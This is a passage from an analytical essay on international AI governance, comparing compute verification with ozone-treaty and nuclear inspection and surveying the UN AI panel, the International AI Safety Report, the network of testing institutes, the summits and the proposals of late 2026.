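The global measurements did not show where the CFC-11 came from. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used data from two stations downwind of China, in South Korea and Japan, to trace peaks in the gas back along the wind. Emissions from eastern China had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheap and worked well.

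The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, although they reported far less illegal production than the emissions implied. Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly the level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China also fell sharply.

This is one of the best examples of a serious violation being detected under a treaty, but luck played a part. The two stations happened to be in the right place to detect emissions from eastern China. Many other industrial regions had no comparable stations, so researchers could not say where the rest of the increase came from. The extra emissions had also continued for more than five years before anyone published evidence of them, and foam made in that time will go on leaking.

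The method's advantage over nuclear inspection is that the country being monitored cannot block it. Scientists could measure the gas in the air over South Korea and Japan without China's permission. If they had needed access to factories in Shandong, they might have waited as long as the IAEA has waited for access in Iran.

### What could AI inspectors measure?

Training an AI model requires many specialised chips, a building and a lot of electricity, although it releases no gas that inspectors could detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers three jobs for inspectors: locating computing hardware, checking that known hardware is not performing a large training run, and confirming that a developer's test results are genuine. The report uses computation as a proxy for danger because the science of AI safety is not yet mature enough to support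 a more direct rule.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system modelled on the IAEA. Cloud companies would verify the identity of large customers, and officials would track important components from the factory. Chips would contain tamper-resistant monitors, and inspectors would audit data centres. Satellite images and electricity use might reveal hidden sites. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before inspectors had visited it, so the paper gives the IAEA too much credit for uncovering Iran's secret enrichment plants in the early 2000s.

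The technical tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

| Task | Possible method | Can inspectors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the chips at a declared data centre | Visits and serial numbers | Yes, with enough staff |
| Find undeclared data centres | Chip sales, satellite images, electricity use | Probably for large sites, less certain if a government hides them |
| Check what known chips are computing | Monitors in or near the hardware, records of training | Not reliably against a determined cheat |
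| Check whether the resulting model is dangerous | Tests and examination of its internal workings | Only in part, and experts disagree about the results |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes visits to data centres as feasible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It cites a separate assessment that the strictest kind of audit is not yet possible. Such an audit would include surprise visits, destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception.

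In theory, cryptography could replace some of the trust by letting a developer prove mathematically that it had run a particular computation without revealing the data. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a rough estimate of a 500,000-fold computing overhead, and earlier systems did not keep the model's design secret. These limits rule the method out for frontier models for now.

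Small hidden sites are another difficulty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an analysis suggesting that inspectors could detect a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It acknowledges that this number rests on one study and that active concealment makes it much less certain. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a cluster of that size would reach the EU's threshold in

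10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

or 29 days. It would reach California's threshold, which is ten times higher, in under ten months. A government could therefore train a model that these laws regulate on a cluster barely large enough to detect.

The problem also gets harder with time. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has hardly changed since the IAEA set its limits. But better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites to maintain the same protection.

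Inspectors could know everything about the hardware and still not know what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with inspections under a 1987 American-Soviet missile treaty. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring radiation from the warheads, since the SS-20 had three and the SS-25 only one. AI researchers have no comparable instrument that could settle a dispute between governments over whether a model is dangerous.

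### For and against an "IAEA for AI"

On 22 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a body that would set AI standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI passed agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

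The best reason to create an inspectorate is that governments are unlikely to restrain their own developers if they suspect that other countries are cheating. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary, argues that AI arms control would fail without a way to check commitments. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, believe that governments can place limits on frontier development that outsiders can verify and audit. This is more plausible because the chip industry is so concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The CFC industry was also concentrated, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's supply.

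An inspectorate could also start before all the technology is ready. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA had no standard inspection agreement until about thirteen years after it was founded. The paper proposes starting with trial audits of data centres, with full inspections as a long-term goal. That order is sensible, but on the IAEA's timetable an AI agency founded in 2027 would not settle its inspection rules until about 2040.

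Sceptics doubt that governments can contain AI at all. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control. Uranium has to be mined and enriched, but anyone who steals a trained model can copy it in hours. Counting chips would at best slow the training of new models, and it would not contain models whose weights are already public.

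Politics may be an even greater obstacle. The IAEA's strictest rules apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT accept inspections only at civil sites they offer. An AI inspectorate that was as lenient with the leading powers would miss most of the danger, since the most capable developers are in the United States and China. Both countries would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable facilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that governments could misuse verification tools and that evaders could learn from research on them. After the attacks on Iran, a government might also hesitate to give an international agency a list of its data centres.

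*How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after inspectors found a violation. Iran shows why the second question matters. If an AI agency took 15 months to refer a case to the Security Council, the United States or China could then veto any action, and those are the two countries the agency would mainly have to inspect.

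The ozone treaty offers some better ideas, though it addressed an easier problem. DuPont supported phasing out CFCs once it expected to sell substitutes, and the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain from cutting them even if no other country did. AI has no harmless substitute that does the same work. A country that limits its developers when others do not may fall behind its rivals while remaining exposed to their mistakes.

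Governments could still copy the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members. If the few countries that control the chip supply sold advanced chips only to members that accepted inspections, most other countries would find it worthwhile to join. A fund could help poorer members pay for computing power and their own testers, as the Multilateral Fund paid for new factories. China would be harder to persuade, because it makes some of its own chips and is already subject to American export controls.

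The adjustment procedure would suit an AI treaty's limits better than the treaty's tests. A proposal must be circulated six months before a meeting, and the decision normally takes effect six months after official notice, so an adjustment normally takes at least a year. On METR's trend, AI time horizons grow tenfold in that time. Members could vote on which developers must accept inspectors and let a technical committee replace tests whenever necessary.

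Countries negotiating an AI treaty would also have to agree on how to count votes. At first, an adjustment to the ozone treaty needed the support of countries that together consumed at least half of the chemicals, which protected the largest users. An amendment text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. An AI treaty could begin with votes weighted by computing power, to reassure the countries with the most to lose. But the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it could block any change alone, and China, which could not, would probably insist on its own veto.

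## International AI bodies: panels, networks and summits

Since 2023 governments have set up a UN scientific panel, a yearly UN conference, a separate report on AI safety, a network of national testing institutes and a series of summits. These initiatives assess evidence, compare test methods and collect promises, but none of them can demand access to a model. No treaty limits AI as the Montreal Protocol limits CFCs, and no international inspectorate checks AI developers.

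| | Members | Secretariat | Money | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts with three-year terms | Staff from several UN agencies | Existing UN resources and donations | The General Assembly |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | The same | The same | The General Assembly |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | Britain's AI Security Institute | Mainly the British government | In practice, the British government |
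| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Coordinated by the British institute | Each member pays for its own work | The members, by leaving |
| AI summits | Whomever the host invites | The host government | The host government | Nobody has to; a year without a host is enough |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two bodies have the firmest legal basis of the five. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 with one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must summarise existing research in a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, and can publish shorter briefs in between. Its members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel does not test models, and its remit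 excludes military AI.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its report there, governments and others discuss it without voting on rules, and two co-chairs write a summary.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, the American delegate complained that the selection had not been transparent and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Secretary-General António Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Countries cede little authority to a panel that cannot prescribe anything, so the American objection makes more sense as a warning about what might come next. The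 vote also showed an advantage of the General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, which is very quick by UN standards. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covered seven areas, from AI science to child safety, and warned that by the time evidence of a harm is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This warning restates Collingridge's dilemma.

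The panel's resources are much weaker than its legal basis. The resolution provides a secretariat only "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages governments, foundations and companies to make donations, which the UN must make public. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN's own technology office, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates, so they spread the work across several agencies. As a result, no single agency can easily take over the panel, but the panel has no guaranteed staff of its own. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments left the panel's working methods undefined because they could not agree on them.

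The General Assembly may decide on the future of both bodies at a review in September 2027. The panel members' three-year terms run until early 2029, so the Assembly could rewrite or end the panel's mandate about halfway through their terms. The resolution sets no expiry date, and it is unclear what would happen if the Assembly made no decision.

Before then, the Dialogue has a harder job than in its first year. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, had never before taken part in an international discussion of AI. The co-chairs' summary, finished in September, recorded continuing disagreement about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains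 that its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must get governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities. In the ten months between the two meetings, AI time horizons will grow about sevenfold if METR's trend continues.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower than the UN panel. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. It covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on what the systems can do, what risks they pose, and how well anyone can test and control them. Its writers, like the UN panel, summarise existing research. Bengio has the final word on the text, but government representatives comment on drafts and can record dissent. Ireland's representative did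 so in 2024, objecting that the tone of the interim edition was "excessively negative".

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024, and Britain published it at the end of January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than those in the report on several difficult benchmarks. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about the results at the front. The report, nearly 300 pages long, was therefore partly out of date when it appeared, and the next edition was a year away.

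Bengio's team added shorter "key updates" between the main editions because it judged that the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication. The first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities. It reported that several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The second update, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

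The updates were a sensible reform and easy to introduce. The chair and the secretariat could decide on them without a vote, a new mandate or agreement from 30 governments. But a short update written in weeks cannot get as much review as a full edition. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the UN panel's thematic briefs have the same weakness.

The report's political support has been less steady. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had backed the first full edition but declined to back the second. The report appeared anyway, which is a good sign for its independence, but it lost the support of the government with the most influence over frontier developers.

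### Legitimacy or speed

The best-known argument for having two scientific reports came from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University held in July 2024. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) set out what an ideal assessment would offer and concluded that no single organisation could provide it.

Their reasoning turns on three conflicts.

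- **Scope.** A report on the dangers of advanced AI alone will frustrate countries that worry more about missing its benefits. A report on everything is slower to write and gives governments more to argue about.
- **Sources.** Insisting on peer-reviewed research protects quality but excludes much of the newest work, and companies keep some of the most important data secret.
- **Authorship.** Governments are more likely to accept findings that they helped to write. They also take longer and may water the findings down.

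Representatives of 195 governments approve the summaries of reports by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, line by line. This gives the summaries unusual weight in negotiations, but a full assessment cycle typically takes five to seven years.

Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved. Independent scientists would produce a narrow one on advanced AI at least once a year, with little input from governments. This second report would have a permanent home and long-term funding. The two teams could share experts and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

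Governments instead created a UN panel that combines the broad scope of the first proposed report with the yearly schedule and scientific independence of the second. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientific process at the UN, because it might give less attention to the gravest risks without gaining the political support that comes from involving governments. Developing countries had asked for governments to have a larger role, but richer countries refused.

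The warning was reasonable in 2024, but the UN's choice looks better now. A government that votes against a panel's existence would be unlikely to approve its conclusions line by line, and a report that took five years would come too late to be useful for frontier AI. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the panel's findings. The Dialogue is supposed to handle the political side, but governments there only discuss the report.

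The narrow report continued, as the proposal recommended, but it never got a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts on four criteria.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
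| International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network's rating of "strong" for resistance to political disputes has held up poorly. The assessment assumed that a small group of friendly countries with a technical task would be unlikely to fall out. Within six months, the United States had a new government with a different attitude to AI safety.

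Bengio now chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. This should make the two projects easy to coordinate. But their reports are less of a check on each other than they would be under separate leaders, and both projects would suffer if he stepped down.

### The network of institutes

Ten governments and the EU announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The United States chaired its first meeting, in San Francisco that November. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China.

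The network's most concrete work has been three joint testing exercises, in which institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare the results. For the first, shortly before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. They found that small differences in how testers set up a model could change its score. Governments need to be able to reproduce each other's results before they can use them to agree on a limit.

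Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025. The institutes tested two openly available models with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against deliberate attempts to get round them. The institutes also compared AI systems that graded the answers with human reviewers, and concluded that they still needed the humans. In November 2026 the UN panel also drew attention to the problem of weaker safeguards in other languages, in a brief on countries' capacity to test AI that Guterres cited in Barbados. The panel found that more than a thousand languages already have some of the foundations that better models would need.

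The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests of hacking. The participants focused more on method than on scores because they were still learning how to test agents. For example, they examined how an agent's results depend on the number of attempts and the computing power it is allowed.

None of this work produced a judgment on a frontier model before its release. The exercises mostly used models that anyone could download, so they did not depend on developers' cooperation, but they also revealed little about the most dangerous systems. They are still useful, because a testing body in a small country can build on them and avoid repeating some of their mistakes.

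American policy changed the network's leadership, its name and perhaps its ambitions. The United States left staff of its own institute out of its delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025, renamed the institute that June, and does not appear among the participants in the third exercise. In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and the British institute became its coordinator. The United States stayed a member, and a less controversial name may have been needed to keep it. The new name is also more accurate, because the group mainly compares measurements.

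The network still has no independent secretariat. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI website that draws on a report by the non-profit The Future Society, compared three ways to provide one. Rotating the secretariat among members spreads influence but loses institutional memory. Basing it permanently in one country preserves that memory, but other members may suspect the host of setting the agenda. Housing it in an international organisation such as the OECD could bring in more countries and allow contributions in proportion to their wealth, though it would probably be slower and find it harder to work with companies. The present arrangement is closest to a secretariat based in one country.

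The article also suggested that members could recognise each other's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in ten countries. But it warned that institutes that relied on each other for critical work would suffer if a political dispute ended the cooperation. When the White House interrupted the British institute's access to new models in September 2026, recognising American evaluations would not have made up for the loss, because the American centre had stopped publishing them.

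### The summits

The summits have no permanent organisation. Each host chooses the guests, the agenda and even the name, which has changed from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" to "AI Impact Summit".

| Summit | Months since the last | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | – | Declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 6 | Safety commitments by 16 companies; plan for the network of institutes |
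| Paris, February 2025 | 9 | Declaration on inclusive AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 12 | Voluntary declaration by more than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

The intervals between summits have doubled while the technology has sped up, and the later summits gave more time to investment and access than to catastrophic risk. *Safer together* predicted this drift under a rotating secretariat. The broader agenda also brought in more countries, since few governments outside the richest would travel to a meeting only about the dangers of models they do not build.

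Summits have still produced more than communiqués. The Safety Report and the network each began at a summit. In Seoul, companies promised that before the following summit they would publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Most of the leading developers did, though some were late, and California later made a similar promise a legal duty. But the summits had no secretariat, so nobody was responsible for checking whether the frameworks were any good. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027.

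### Three proposals from late 2026

After the summer's accidents with AI agents, the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and a quick way to report and classify incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed ways for states to verify what frontier systems can do, and narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). The United States rejected international controls at the meeting, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Three initiatives followed within ten weeks.

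**The Paris Call.** President Emmanuel Macron announced this declaration on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives the text and lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. More signatories can join (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*), which probably explains most of the difference. Two weeks after the announcement, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

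Developers that signed the declaration promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. This goes further than most laws on frontier AI, which say little about internal use. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. But developers accept independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration contains no deadlines, common limits on risk or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

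The Paris Call creates no standing body. It names no host or budget for the repository, and on incidents the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Macron has since argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles. If the EU adopted that idea, the promise would gain some force without any new organisation.

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) both reported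 a one-year deadline.

So far this is a request to start negotiating. It might lead to a standing body, because someone would have to carry out the independent oversight, but Guterres did not specify one. The next day he told the Security Council to build on the panel and the Dialogue (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Neither currently has a mandate to oversee developers. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. The natural occasion is the September 2027 review, when the Assembly could give the task to the panel or a new body.

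**The Manchester Compact.** In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The British government wants members to agree on the four principles that Burnham put to MPs in November, the first of which is human control of AI. It has also offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

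The Compact too is a promise so far, and the announcement mentioned no new organisation. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, and its presidency passes to another country each year, so an agreement reached in 2027 could fade in 2028. But in 2009, after the financial crisis, G20 leaders created a lasting body, the Financial Stability Board, which has a small permanent staff in Basel and reviews how its members apply common standards. It cannot compel anyone, yet it has lasted for 17 years, through changes of government in most of its member countries. Britain would do well to aim for something similar during its presidency.

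Governments' signatures show what they are willing to accept. Britain, France and Japan did not join September's appeal for an international body that would verify compliance, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* made France's absence its headline. Seven weeks later, all three signed the Paris Call, which does not provide for verification.

### Several bodies or one?

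Defenders of loose, overlapping bodies can point to the record since 2024. When the United States turned away from AI safety, it could not end the Safety Report, stop the UN panel or close the network, because no single organisation ran all three. It could stay in the network while voting against the panel. A central body would have had to choose between losing its most important member and giving it a veto. Small bodies can also change quickly, as Bengio's team did with the key updates, and each can suit a different group of countries.

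The reply is that the bodies are less separate than they look. The British institute provides the Safety Report's secretariat, coordinates the network and will draft the standards for the Manchester Compact. Suppose each of these three, and the UN panel, had a one-in-five chance of collapsing over the next few years. If the four risks were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

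or 1 in 625. If the first three would fall together with the British institute, it would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 1 in 25. The numbers are invented, but the dependence is real, and no law protects the institute. Overlap also lets governments and companies pick the forum that asks least of them. A small country can hardly send experts to all of them.

Small countries have the most to gain from one central organisation. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained at Bridgetown that states like hers seldom have a say in the rules that affect them. She wants governments to buy foreign models only on the condition that they can cut them off in an emergency. Barbados alone cannot impose that condition on OpenAI, but a UN body might impose it for every country. A single organisation could also keep permanent staff, define an "incident" once for all countries, and take responsibility when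 a warning goes unanswered. At present, a government that discovers a dangerous fault in a foreign model has no obvious international office to call.

A central body with real powers would need both the United States and China to take part, and the US government rejected international controls as recently as September. Other governments could found one without the United States, but it would have no authority over most of the developers it was meant to supervise. Negotiations would take years even with goodwill. A weak central body might be worse than none if governments used it as an excuse to stop funding the other bodies.

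The case for centralisation is much stronger for a few narrow tasks than for oversight as a whole. Incident reporting is the clearest example. Altman, Bengio and the signatories in Paris all want a common way to classify and share incident reports, and countries that disagree about much else could use the same form. A small permanent office, funded by several governments, could keep the register and the repository of test results that the Paris signatories promised. It would need perhaps a few dozen people and no power over anyone. The panel, the Safety Report and the national institutes could all use its data and still work at their own pace.
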